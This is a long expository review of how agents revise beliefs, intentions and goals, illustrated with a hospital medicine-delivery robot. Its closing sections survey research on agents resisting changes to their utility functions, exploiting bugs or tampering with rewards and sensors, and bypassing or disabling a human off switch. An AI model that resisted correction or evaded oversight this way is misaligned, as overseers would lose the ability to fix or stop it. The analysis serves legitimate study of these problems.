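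Khan and Lespérance give the example of an agent who wants, in order of priority, to be rich, get a PhD and be happy. She knows that the PhD is incompatible with either of the other goals, so she pursues wealth and happiness. Then she goes bankrupt and can no longer be rich. The PhD is now her highest achievable goal, so she chooses it and stops pursuing happiness, although happiness is no harder to achieve than before. Khan and Lespérance acknowledge that her chosen goals are less persistent than Bratman's intentions. They compare the model to a filter that is automatically overridden whenever a more important goal becomes available.

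Unlike this optimising agent, the committed agent in Khan and Lespérance's programming language SR-APL permanently drops a goal that it cannot achieve. Suppose the lift that the robot needs to deliver medicine stops for two minutes, and the robot's next goal is to tow laundry. The optimising robot sets off for the laundry, then turns back when the lift restarts. The committed robot tows the laundry and never delivers the medicine unless somebody asks again. But if the lift stopped and started all morning, the optimising robot might finish neither job. As future work, Khan and Lespérance suggest an agent that is strongly committed to its chosen goals and overrides them only under specific conditions.

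Other researchers have studied the steps of revision or the structure of plans. In 2007, van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge gave procedures for updating beliefs and intentions together, and a logic for describing the resulting mental states. A programmer can follow these procedures to revise an agent's beliefs and intentions, but van Zee and colleagues point out that they come with no theorem linking them to a ranking of possible worlds. In 2012, Shapiro, Sardina and colleagues studied conflicting intentions in agents with hierarchical plans. Unlike a flat list of actions and times, a hierarchy can distinguish a failed means from a failed end, so the robot could discard "take the main lift" and keep the goal above it, "get the medicine upstairs".

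### Goals supported by beliefs

The flat list causes a different problem when the end becomes impossible but the means is still possible. Suppose the doctor cancels the order and the robot learns that it can no longer hand over the medicine. The robot drops (handover, 2). The lift still works, so P5 requires the robot to keep its intention to take the lift at time 1, and it rides upstairs for no reason. Van Zee and colleagues left the purposes of intentions out of their theory to keep the analysis simple. They expect that adding goals would let an agent replace a failed intention instead of just deleting it.

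Khan and Lespérance suggest storing each subgoal together with its parent. A robot's goal would be "take the lift and deliver the medicine", not just "take the lift". In their framework, an agent that drops a goal also drops every goal that implies it, so dropping the delivery removes the lift ride. If only the lift fails, the combined goal becomes inactive, but the separate goal of delivering the medicine remains.

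Another approach links goals to the beliefs that justify them. Khan and Lespérance describe a model by da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and Amgoud in which rules generate an agent's desires from its beliefs and other desires. One of the robot's rules might be "if a doctor has ordered medicine for a ward, want it delivered there". When the robot learns that the doctor has cancelled the order, no rule supports the desire any longer, so the robot drops it. If the cancellation turns out to be a mistake, the rule generates the desire again. A separate function then selects which desires the robot pursues.

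Khan and Lespérance object that this model checks plans for consistency using ordinary propositional logic, without a proper account of what actions require and what they change over time. They also point out that if the agent's preferences leave some desires unranked, there may be several best sets of intentions and no basis for choosing among them.

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Fabio Paglieri gave a broader account in 2007, in which beliefs support a goal at every stage from desire to intention. The agent needs a belief that gives it a reason to pursue the goal, and it must not believe that the goal is already satisfied or impossible. It also needs beliefs about the drawbacks of pursuing the goal, its conflicts with other goals, which goal is preferable and, finally, the means of achieving the chosen goal. The robot's belief about the doctor's order gives it a reason to deliver, and its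 belief about the lift is a belief about means.

On this view, the effect of a false belief depends on what it supports. If the robot wrongly concludes that the lift is broken, it loses one way to deliver but still has a reason to deliver, so it can look for another way. If it wrongly concludes that the doctor has cancelled the order, it loses its reason to deliver and won't look for another way. A designer could therefore have the robot confirm a cancellation with the ward before acting on it, but accept a report about the lift more readily. Checking takes time, and a robot that waited for confirmation might deliver medicine the patient no longer needed.

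### When the new report is false

R1 requires an agent to accept whatever it learns. A robot that reads an old "out of service" sign on a repaired lift must therefore replace a true belief with a false one, and then drops a plan that would have worked. Both changes satisfy all the postulates, which, like Bratman's norms, concern only whether the agent's beliefs and intentions fit together.

In van Zee and colleagues' example of a complete revision method, an agent gives up a belief that new information contradicts, however confident it was. Each possible world has a rank, and the agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds of rank 0. When it learns φ, it lowers all the worlds where φ is true by the same amount, until the most plausible of them has rank 0, and raises all the others by 1. Suppose the robot is so sure the lift works that the most plausible world with a broken lift has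 rank 5. After the robot reads the sign, that world has rank 0 and the most plausible world with a working lift has rank 1. These final ranks would be the same if the broken-lift world had started at rank 50.

Suppose a nurse then tells the robot that the sign is old. The working lift returns to rank 0 and the broken lift moves to rank 1, so the robot again believes that the lift works, though less firmly than before. But its intention to take the lift does not return. P4 allows the revised set to contain only current intentions and the new one, so the planner would have to add the lift ride again. If the robot had believed that there was no other way up, it would also have lost its intention to make the handover.

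The optimising theories recover more easily. Grant and colleagues' agent compares all its available plans after each change, so it would go back to the main lift if that was still the best option. Khan and Lespérance's agent keeps the delivery on its list. Their framework, like SR-APL, uses knowledge, but they expect much of it to extend to belief. In a version that used belief, the correction would make the goal active again. Van Zee and colleagues' database avoids needless changes while its beliefs are true, but it keeps no record of what it deleted. A programmer could reduce the damage by suspending the lift ride instead of deleting it, as the goal life cycle of Harland and colleagues allows, but none of these approaches helps if the correction comes after noon.

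Some logicians therefore reject R1 and allow an agent to refuse new information, an approach called non-prioritised revision. In one form, Makinson's screened revision, the agent protects a core of beliefs and rejects any report that contradicts it. In another, credibility-limited revision, the agent accepts a report only if it is credible enough and otherwise keeps its beliefs unchanged. If the robot has just seen passengers leave the lift, it could protect the belief that the lift is running and ignore the sign.

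Van Zee and colleagues mention the possibility of operators that do not always accept a new intention, but follow the usual AGM assumption that the agent has already decided whether to make the update. This is reasonable, since a rule for incorporating information need not also include a test of its source. But the theory then leaves out the hard part of the problem, which is deciding whether to accept the information. The robot still has to compare the sign with what it already believes about the lift, and those beliefs may also be wrong.

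If the robot protects a false belief, it will reject a true report that contradicts it. A robot that never questions the building's status feed would ignore an accurate out-of-order sign and wait at a broken lift. The robot also keeps no record of a report it rejects outright. If five people independently tell it that the lift is broken, it might reject each report in turn, although together they would be strong evidence.

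Probabilities let the robot take an out-of-service sign into account without treating it as certain. Suppose the lift is out of service 5 per cent of the time, and technicians put up a sign in 90 per cent of those cases. When the lift is running, an old sign is still on the door 2 per cent of the time. A robot that sees a sign should put the probability that the lift is out of service at about 70 per cent (0.045 ÷ 0.064).

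The robot could also test the report by pressing the lift button before dropping its plan. Suppose another route would take five minutes longer, and a running lift arrives within a minute of a call 95 times in 100. The chance that the lift will come is about 28 per cent (0.30 × 0.95), so pressing the button saves about 1.4 minutes on average and takes one. The robot should press it unless a minute's delay would make it miss the noon deadline. These figures could also be wrong, and the robot could not tell that from a single sign or failed call.

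## When the agent's model of its actions is wrong

The robot learns little about the lift from one failed call, but over many calls it can estimate how often the lift comes. Its estimate depends on which success rates it considers possible. If all of them are wrong, more data makes the robot confident in a wrong rate.

### Learning when every hypothesis is false

Suppose the designer gave the robot two hypotheses: a call brings the lift 90 per cent of the time, or 70 per cent of the time. A worn relay has since cut the true rate to 20 per cent. The robot starts with equal confidence in both hypotheses and updates by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to each result. A failed call has a probability of 0.3 under the lower figure and 0.1 under the higher one, so it triples the odds in favour of 0.7. A successful call multiplies those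 odds by 7/9. After ten calls with two successes, the odds are

(7/9)² × 3⁸ ≈ 3,969 to 1

The robot is now almost certain that the lift comes seven times in ten, after seeing it come twice in ten.

Its belief settles on 0.7 because that is the less wrong of the two figures. The statistician Robert Berk proved a general version of this in 1966, and *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits him with the first study of how a Bayesian's beliefs develop when the truth is not among the hypotheses. As *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents the result, beliefs concentrate on whichever of the agent's hypotheses have the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution. The divergence measures how much worse a hypothesis predicts the data, on average, than the truth would. For a call with a true success rate p and a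 hypothesised rate q, it is

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

When p = 0.2, D is about 0.53 for the 0.7 hypothesis and about 1.36 for the 0.9 hypothesis. Berk's theorem concerns independent observations from an unchanging source.

Bayes' rule cannot bring the robot to 0.2, because it only moves probability between hypotheses that already have a nonzero probability. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) makes the same point about much larger models.

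The error also affects what the robot does. Suppose each call takes a minute, and using a porter instead of the lift adds three minutes to the trip. The robot believes the success rate is 0.7, so it expects to wait about 1.4 minutes for the lift and keeps calling. At the true rate, the average wait is five minutes, so it should use the porter. Since the robot treats calls as independent, it expects to wait another 1.4 minutes after every failure.

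The agent's near-certainty is not evidence that its model is right. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives the example of two hypotheses, success rates of 0.2 and 0.8, that are equally far from the truth, as they are when the true rate is 0.5. Each success then multiplies the odds for 0.8 by four, and each failure divides them by four. After 100 calls, successes and failures typically differ by about ten, so a Bayesian agent that considered only these two hypotheses would give odds of about a million to one for whichever one chance had favoured.

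A robot's observations also depend on what it does. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) explains that if an agent's actions settle into stable proportions, its beliefs settle on the hypotheses that come closest to the truth for that mix of actions. Suppose a robot assumes that a hospital's two lifts are equally reliable, and that both come either 30 per cent or 80 per cent of the time when called. In fact, the main lift comes 20 per cent of the time and the goods lift 90 per cent. The robot becomes sure that the rate for both lifts is 30 per cent if it mostly calls the main lift, or 80 per cent if it mostly calls the goods lift.

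### Checking whether any hypothesis fits

The robot can use Bayes' rule to find which of its hypotheses fits the data better, but it needs a test of fit to check whether that hypothesis fits well. If the success rate were 0.7, the probability of two or fewer successes in ten calls would be only about 0.0016. Suppose the robot's program raises an alarm whenever a result as low as the one observed, or lower, has a probability below 0.01 under the best hypothesis. Two successes in ten calls would then trigger the alarm. Comparing 0.7 with 0.9 would never raise an alarm, because one of them always fits better than the other.

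The test may not detect the error quickly. If the true rate is 0.2, the robot gets two or fewer successes in about 68 per cent of sets of ten calls, so the test has about a 90 per cent chance of raising an alarm within twenty calls. If 0.7 is correct, the test gives a false alarm about once in 630 sets, or roughly once every ten months for a robot that makes twenty calls a day.

An alarm shows that something is wrong with the model but not what. The designer could then let the robot consider every success rate from 0 to 1. If it treats them all as equally likely at first, two successes in ten calls lead it to an estimate of 0.25, which is close to the truth. This would have been a better model from the start, but it still assumes that the rate is constant. Suppose the lift always comes in the morning and never in the afternoon. If the robot makes the same number of calls in each, it settles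 on 0.5. The total number of successes fits that estimate, so a test based on the total finds nothing wrong. A test for long runs of failures would detect the problem, but the designer would have to think to include one.

### Responding to surprises with new goals

The robot also needs a way to respond to an alarm. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, proposed a design in which unexpected events can lead an agent to adopt new goals. Goal-driven autonomy is a loop with five steps:

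1. Predict: the planner produces a plan and a description of what should be true after each action. The robot expects the lift doors to open after it presses the button.
2. Detect a discrepancy: the program compares each observation with the prediction. The doors stay shut and the corridor is dark.
3. Explain it: the program looks for a cause, such as a power cut.
4. Form a new goal: the explanation may call for a goal that nobody gave the robot, such as getting the medicine into a fridge with emergency power.
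5. Choose among goals: the program decides whether to pursue the new goal, the delivery or something else, and sends its choice to the planner.

The program needs the explanation because the same observation can call for different goals. If the doors stay shut because someone is loading beds, the robot should wait.

In Molineaux and colleagues' agent, ARTUE, experts write the rules that link situations to goals. In *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*, Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011) tested whether an agent could instead learn which goal suits each situation. Their agent, T-ARTUE, stores past situations with the goal an expert chose in each. When it meets a discrepancy, it finds the most similar stored situation and adopts the same goal. The less similar the two situations are, the more likely it is to ask the expert.

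T-ARTUE trained on two scenarios in a US Navy training simulator. In Sub Hunt, it had to respond to submarines, mines and a ship in distress. In Iceberg, it faced a storm, a newly formed iceberg and a sinking ship. Each scenario had 30 trials with random starting conditions, and the whole procedure was repeated ten times. Programs acted as the expert, and ARTUE, with its hand-written rules, was the baseline. When the expert criticised every mistake after each trial, T-ARTUE reached 90 per cent of ARTUE's performance after 5 trials in Sub Hunt and 15 in Iceberg. It asked an average of 26.9 questions in Sub Hunt and 11.2 in Iceberg.

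Powell and colleagues then varied how often the expert criticised a mistake. With less criticism, the agent learned more slowly but did nearly as well in the end. With no criticism, it sometimes failed catastrophically because it had made a wrong assumption early on that it could not correct by asking questions. Asking probably didn't help because the agent asks mostly about unfamiliar situations, so it is unlikely to ask about a familiar one for which it has stored the wrong goal.

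The experiment shows how quickly an agent can learn to match another program's choices of goal when its teacher always knows the answer, but not how well the agent notices errors in its own model.

The loop reacts only when an observation differs from a prediction, so some errors never trigger it. If the order names the wrong medicine, everything on the errand happens as expected. The robot might carry an infection between wards on its wheels without any of its sensors registering it. The faulty lift is a borderline case. If the planner predicts that the lift will come, each failed call is a discrepancy, but the loop explains each one separately. "Someone is holding the doors" is a reasonable explanation for one failure, but not for eight failures in ten calls. To notice the pattern, the robot would have to keep a count of failures and test it.

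### When the explanation is missing from the model

The explanations also come from the agent's model. *Learning Unknown Event Models* (Molineaux and Aha, 2014) deals with events missing from the model. Its agent, FoolMeTwice, looks for a history that accounts for everything it has observed. Each known event it assumes took place, and each change it makes to the starting conditions, adds a penalty of 1. Each inconsistency it leaves unexplained adds a penalty of 10. If the history with the lowest total penalty still leaves an inconsistency unexplained, the agent infers that an unknown event happened at about that time.

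The agent then looks for conditions that were present when the event could have happened and absent at other times. Molineaux and Aha illustrate this with *The Princess Bride*, in which Buttercup sinks into lightning sand. An agent that knew nothing about lightning sand could learn that she starts to sink when she stands on sandy ground, and plan a route around the sand next time. If a learned rule later makes false predictions, the agent can discard it and learn again. In simulated navigation tasks, agents that learned such rules took less time than versions that did not.

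The costs lead the agent to prefer familiar explanations. A history with nine unlikely but known events costs 9, which is less than a history with one unknown event. If a robot with a similar program found a storeroom where ward 3 should be, it might therefore conclude that it had taken a wrong turn and misread two signs. Molineaux and Aha also assume that the same conditions always produce the same events, and their agent can describe a new event only in terms its model already contains. The robot could learn that the lift never comes during visiting hours if its model includes visiting hours, but it could not learn that the lift comes at random once in every five calls.

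ARTUE uses a separate component for each step of the loop. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) instead uses a single planning method, which breaks large tasks into smaller ones, to form, refine and reformulate goals. This makes the design more coherent, but if all the steps rely on one model, any gap in that model affects every step.

### Learning which plans work

Programmers usually write a BDI program's plans by hand, but the program can also learn from its failures. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, a survey of 98 papers, distinguishes learning to choose a plan from learning to create or repair one.

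Choosing a plan is the easier problem, because the plan library supplies the options and every attempt ends in success or failure. The survey cites Airiau and colleagues, who in 2009 used decision trees to help agents avoid repeating failed actions. A decision tree predicts an outcome from a series of simple tests. In 2010 and 2011, Dhirendra Singh and colleagues (not the Singh who criticised Cohen and Levesque) used these trees to estimate how likely a plan was to succeed, and updated them as the agent gained experience. If the robot recorded the time of each attempt, its tree might show that the lift plan works 90 per cent of the time outside visiting hours and 20 per cent during them. The program could then choose the porter during visiting hours, having in effect learned a better context condition for the lift plan.

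A learned condition can be wrong too. If the program treats it as a strict yes or no, a few early failures could rule out a good plan permanently. If the program treats it as a probability, it can still try the plan occasionally and detect, for example, that a technician has fixed the lift. If the lift plan takes three minutes longer than the porter on average, trying it on one errand in twenty adds about nine seconds per errand. The tree also has to include the right information. If the lift fails whenever cleaners switch it off, and the robot doesn't record when the cleaners are working, the tree can learn only the lift's average failure rate.

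Learning what each action does would help the agent plan as well as choose. Molineaux and Aha describe several attempts at this. In 2007, Pasula and colleagues showed how an agent could learn the effects of its actions in a world with realistic physics and some randomness, if it could observe everything. In 2010, Zhuo and colleagues derived rules for actions from records of plans an agent had carried out, but those rules did not allow for randomness. A robot with a faulty lift needs to handle both randomness and incomplete observation, since the lift is unreliable and the robot cannot see its wiring. In 2004, Guerra-Hernández and colleagues instead used decision trees to improve plans that had failed.

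Only 25 of the 98 papers in the survey describe agents that update their learned component after deployment. In the other 73, the component is trained once, and 43 of those papers assume that large pre-trained models can cope with new situations. According to the survey, that assumption fails in practice. An agent trained only once could keep using a learned estimate for the lift long after the relay had worn out.

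None of the 98 papers uses learning to generate options. An agent might get better at choosing between the lift and a porter without ever considering a nurse who is about to go upstairs. The survey also proposes future research on "deadline checking", which would mean predicting when a goal is about to become unreachable so that an agent can stop before it wastes more effort.

### Possibilities the agent has never considered

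A robot that has never heard of the annexe gives no probability to the ward being there. It can consider the possibility only after something brings the annexe to its attention, and then it has to fit the annexe in with its other beliefs. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in 2013, called reverse Bayesianism. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states it as

π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F)

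Here E and F are events the agent already knew about, and π₀ and π₁ give their probabilities before and after the discovery. The new possibility lowers the probabilities of the old ones but leaves their ratios unchanged.

Suppose the robot finds the storeroom and considers two explanations, a wrong turn (60 per cent likely) and a faulty camera (40 per cent). Then it learns that wards can move, which gives it a third explanation. If it assigns the third 50 per cent, the first two fall to 30 and 20. If it assigns 10 per cent, they fall to 54 and 36. Both assignments satisfy the rule, so the rule does not determine how likely the new explanation is.

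The evidence that makes an agent aware of a new possibility often also bears on the old ones. If the robot learns about the annexe by reading a sign that directs visitors there, being able to read the sign suggests that its camera works, so the ratio of 60 to 40 should change. *Unforeseen Evidence* handles such cases by separating the addition of new possibilities from ordinary updating on evidence.

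The agent may also hear of a possibility from someone who benefits from mentioning it. A contractor might tell a client about a rare and expensive fault to justify a higher price. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) notes that reverse Bayesianism could lead an agent to beliefs that make no sense given the other party's incentives. The paper therefore applies reverse Bayesianism only to possibilities that the agent cannot rule out after considering why the other party mentioned them.

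None of this helps an agent foresee the annexe, but an agent can still expect to meet something it hasn't thought of. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) explains that Karni and Vierø's original theory did not cover such expectations, though they extended it in 2017 to include them. The 2024 paper describes each observation by whether it matches an earlier one, so an agent can assign a probability to seeing something new without being able to say what it will be.

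One way to choose that probability is to use an estimate by the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good, which divides the number of causes seen exactly once by the total number of failures. If the robot has recorded 200 failed errands, and six of the causes have occurred only once, the chance that the next failure has a new cause is about 3 per cent. The estimate assumes that the robot identified the causes correctly and that conditions in the hospital have not changed.

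### Deciding when to give up

A designer could use such a figure to reserve some probability for the possibility that none of the agent's hypotheses is right. Suppose the robot with the faulty lift reserves 1 per cent, splits the rest between success rates of 0.9 and 0.7, and treats all success rates as equally likely under the reserve. After two successes in ten calls, the reserve rises to about 56 per cent, and under it the next call has only a 25 per cent chance of success. The failed calls now make the robot less confident in the lift, which gives it a reason to find a porter. If the lift instead comes seven times in ten, the reserve falls to about 0.6 per cent, so it does little harm when the model is right.

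This works because the designer could state what the reserve predicts about lift calls. It is much harder to say how likely the robot is to find a storeroom if the explanation is "something I have not thought of". Without that probability, the robot cannot use Bayes' rule to update the reserve. It can still treat the reserve as a reason for caution, for instance by keeping a porter available, but it then has to take such precautions on every errand.

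A limit on attempts is simpler, because it does not require the robot to doubt its model. With one minute per call and three extra minutes for the porter, the average delay under each rule is:

| Rule | Lift comes 70% of the time | Lift comes 20% of the time | Lift never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep calling | 1.4 minutes | 5 minutes | No delivery |
| Use the porter after three failed calls | 1.5 minutes | 4 minutes | 6 minutes |
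| Use the porter after one failed call | 1.9 minutes | 3.4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Use the porter immediately | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |

On average, a limit of three calls delays the robot by less than three seconds if the model is right and saves it about a minute if the true rate is 0.2. If these are the only two possibilities, the limit is worthwhile when the chance that the rate is 0.2 is more than about 4 per cent. But if the porter added ten minutes, giving up would be a mistake at either rate, because even the faulty lift comes after five minutes on average. The right limit depends on the alternative, and a robot with no alternative gains only the time it would have spent waiting by giving up.

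Progress checks compare the state of the whole errand with what the agent expected by that point. In a paper for a 2013 workshop on goal reasoning, Karg and Kirsch describe a simulated patrol robot that scores how normal its situation is by averaging many such comparisons. During a burglary, the score fell when the robot found an open door and a person in the hallway, and fell again when it found the television missing. The burglar also blocked the robot's path, and the resulting delay affected the score. Small delays that seem harmless on their own can add up to a warning. But an average can hide one serious problem, so Karg and Kirsch suggest monitoring critical signs such as smoke separately. They leave open where a robot should get its expectations. If the hospital robot expected long waits for the lift, a long wait caused by a fault would seem normal to it.

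A check based on the deadline does not depend on how often the robot expects the lift to come. Suppose the robot reaches the lift at 11:45, the ride takes two minutes, and a porter needs eight minutes to carry the medicine up. To meet a noon deadline, the robot has to hand the medicine over by 11:52, which leaves time for seven calls. If the lift comes 70 per cent of the time, the chance that all seven fail is about 1 in 4,600, so the check almost never interferes with a sound plan. If it comes 20 per cent of the time, all seven fail about 21 per cent of the time, and in those cases the porter still arrives by noon. A robot without the check would keep calling until 11:58 and deliver late about 5 per cent of the time, or every time if the lift never came. But the check relies on the estimate for the porter, and if the porter really needs twelve minutes, the robot will hand over the medicine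 four minutes too late.

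## Revising goals that are held for their own sake

An agent can judge a means by the goal it serves. If a robot plans to take medicine upstairs by lift and the lift breaks, the robot has a good reason to drop that plan. But an agent holds a final goal for its own sake, so it has no higher goal by which to judge that one mistaken. It can weigh one final goal against its others. If somebody proposes to replace them all, however, the agent can judge the proposal only by its present goals, and the replacement will usually look bad.

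### Why an agent resists a change of goal

Suppose a robot's only final goal is to make as many deliveries as possible, and it makes 20 a day. The staff want to reprogram it to mop floors. The robot predicts that it would then make no deliveries. It judges the change by its present goal, so it counts the loss of 20 deliveries a day and gives no weight to the clean floors.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification for this reason. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and an expected-utility maximiser chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Omohundro allowed that some exceptional systems would want to change their utility functions.

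Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. They describe a program that plays chess through a text interface and earns a reward of up to 1 per move. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every outcome the maximum score of 1. Suppose it earns 0.5 per move when it plays well, but would earn only 0.1 if it stopped caring about chess, and that each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Counting from the next move, playing well forever is worth 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 5. Whether the program uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future:

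| Type of agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever utility function it will have then | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its current utility function, assuming that it will go on acting as it does now | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its current utility function, predicting how the change will affect its actions | 5 | 1 |

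The hedonistic agent changes its goal, and the realistic agent keeps it. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may change its goal by accident. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already given a similar proof for agents that modify themselves only if they expect a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues' proof also covers realistic agents that break ties arbitrarily.

The argument for goal preservation therefore holds only for an agent that foresees how a new goal would change its behaviour and judges that behaviour by its current goal. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent's utility does not depend on which goals it has, and that its surroundings do not react when its goals change. If its surroundings do react, a realistic agent may accept a new goal. For example, if the hospital will scrap the delivery robot unless it adopts clean floors as an additional goal,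 and the robot would still make 15 deliveries a day with both goals, it should accept, because 15 deliveries a day are better by its current goal than none.

A realistic agent's stability is useful only if its goal is right. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent will resist if its designers specified the goal incorrectly and try to change it. An agent whose utility function changes as it learns what people value may similarly want to stop learning. Their theorem also doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the board to get rewards for games it has not won.

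BDI logics give little guidance on when a final goal should change. They let an agent's desires change over time, and an open-minded agent drops an intention once it loses the goal behind it, but the axioms don't specify when it should lose that goal. Theories in which beliefs support goals can explain why a robot stops wanting to make a delivery when a doctor cancels the order. But if the robot wants to make the delivery only because it has a rule to want whatever doctors order, those theories don't determine whether it should have that rule.

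### Goals whose terms disappear from the model

An agent may need to revise a goal because it has found a better model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, its goal no longer has a definite meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects in a model.

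Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which keep their meaning when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, and a reading is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate. A robot whose goal was to get a delivery signal from the scanner in ward 3 could succeed by showing the scanner an empty box with the right label.

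He proposes translating the utility function instead. Suppose the old and new models each have a finite number of states. A map, φ, gives for each new state a probability distribution over the old states it might correspond to. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of those old states:

U_new(new state) = sum over old states of φ(old state, given new state) × U_old(old state)

To find φ, de Blanc's program also looks for a map in the other direction, and adjusts both maps so that either model can be used in place of the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get roughly the prediction that the new model gives directly. The same should hold with the models swapped, and corresponding states should produce similar sensor readings. The program starts with random maps and makes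 small changes that reduce the mismatch.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best map from ten runs, with probabilities rounded, and the resulting utilities. The last column covers a second case, in which the agent wants to stand in the third of the four cells.

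| Cell in the new model | Corresponding cell in the old model | Utility if the goal was the right-hand end | Utility if the goal was the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted the right-hand end still wants it, which seems correct. The agent that wanted the third cell now prefers the fourth. That is right if its designer wanted it to stand one step from the right-hand end, but wrong if the designer wanted it two steps from the left. Both purposes meant the same cell in the old model, so comparing the two models cannot show which one the designer had in mind.

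De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also requires the agent to keep the same sensors and actions, and it loses some information. If the agent translates the middle of the five cells into the old model and back, it has only about a 28 per cent chance of getting the middle cell again.

The method could also mislead the hospital robot when ward 3 moves to the annexe. In the old model, the corridor led to ward 3, and in the new one it leads to a storeroom. If the robot's sensors can't distinguish beds from shelves, the storeroom is the closest match to the old ward, so the robot would translate its goal into delivering medicine to the storeroom. If the robot had a sensor that detected patients, the annexe would be the closer match, but the designer would have to include the sensor before anyone knew the ward would move.

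### Letting a person decide

A designer can also leave the goal partly open from the start. A robot that aims to bring what the doctor prescribed, rather than whatever the order names, has a reason to let a nurse stop it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses the choice facing a robot that wants whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act immediately and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

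Suppose handing over the medicine is worth +10 if it is the right medicine and −10 if it is the wrong one. The robot gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the nurse knows whether it is the right one. If the robot hands over the medicine without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it defers to the nurse, she lets it go ahead only when the medicine is right, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is 4 more than handing over the medicine without asking.

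With U for the value of the action, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the advantage of deferring to a rational human is

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}

For the nurse, this is the smaller of 6 and 4. The first term is what the robot gains over switching itself off, and the second is what it gains over acting without permission. Δ is never negative, and it is positive if the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

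Now suppose the robot's prior rules out the possibility that the medicine is wrong:

| | 40 per cent chance of the wrong medicine | Wrong medicine ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | 2 | 10 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a nurse who is always right | 6 | 10 |
| Defer to a nurse who is wrong 5 per cent of the time | 5.5 | 9.5 |

Deferring no longer has any advantage, and if the nurse ever makes mistakes or the robot loses time by asking, the robot does better by its own estimate to bypass her. More generally, suppose the robot thinks the medicine is wrong with probability q, which is less than one half, and the nurse errs with probability e whether the medicine is right or wrong. The advantage of deferring over acting is then 10(q − e), so the robot defers only if it thinks the nurse is less likely to be wrong than the medicine is. A robot that is certain the medicine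 is right treats every attempt to stop it as the nurse's mistake, so her attempts cannot change its mind.

This result is sometimes what a designer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also study a human who is more likely to make mistakes when less is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

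Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the robot act, π′(U) is the rate at which it rises with U, and a correction is a decision against the robot's best guess. Uncertainty helps only if the human's decisions depend on whether the action is good. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

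Giving the robot more uncertainty than its evidence supports makes it more willing to defer but less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. The researchers also assume that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal. If the robot could check the prescription itself, it might disable the switch, read the prescription, and then decide without the nurse.

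### When the robot cannot represent what people want

The off-switch game gives the robot the right set of possibilities. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when that set is wrong. In its model, a person repeatedly gives orders, and the robot uses them to estimate how much the person cares about various features of an action. The robot then does what seems best by that estimate, even if the person ordered something else. If the robot's model is correct and the person sometimes makes mistakes, the best such robot does better on average than one that always obeys.

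A missing feature can reverse this result. Suppose a nurse can send the robot by a slow, a medium or a fast route, and she chooses the medium one because it avoids a ward where patients are asleep. The robot's model includes speed but not noise. The fast route would be best if she liked speed and the slow route if she disliked it, so no preference about speed alone can explain her choice. The robot therefore treats her order as a mistake and takes another route. If its model included noise, it could explain the order and obey.

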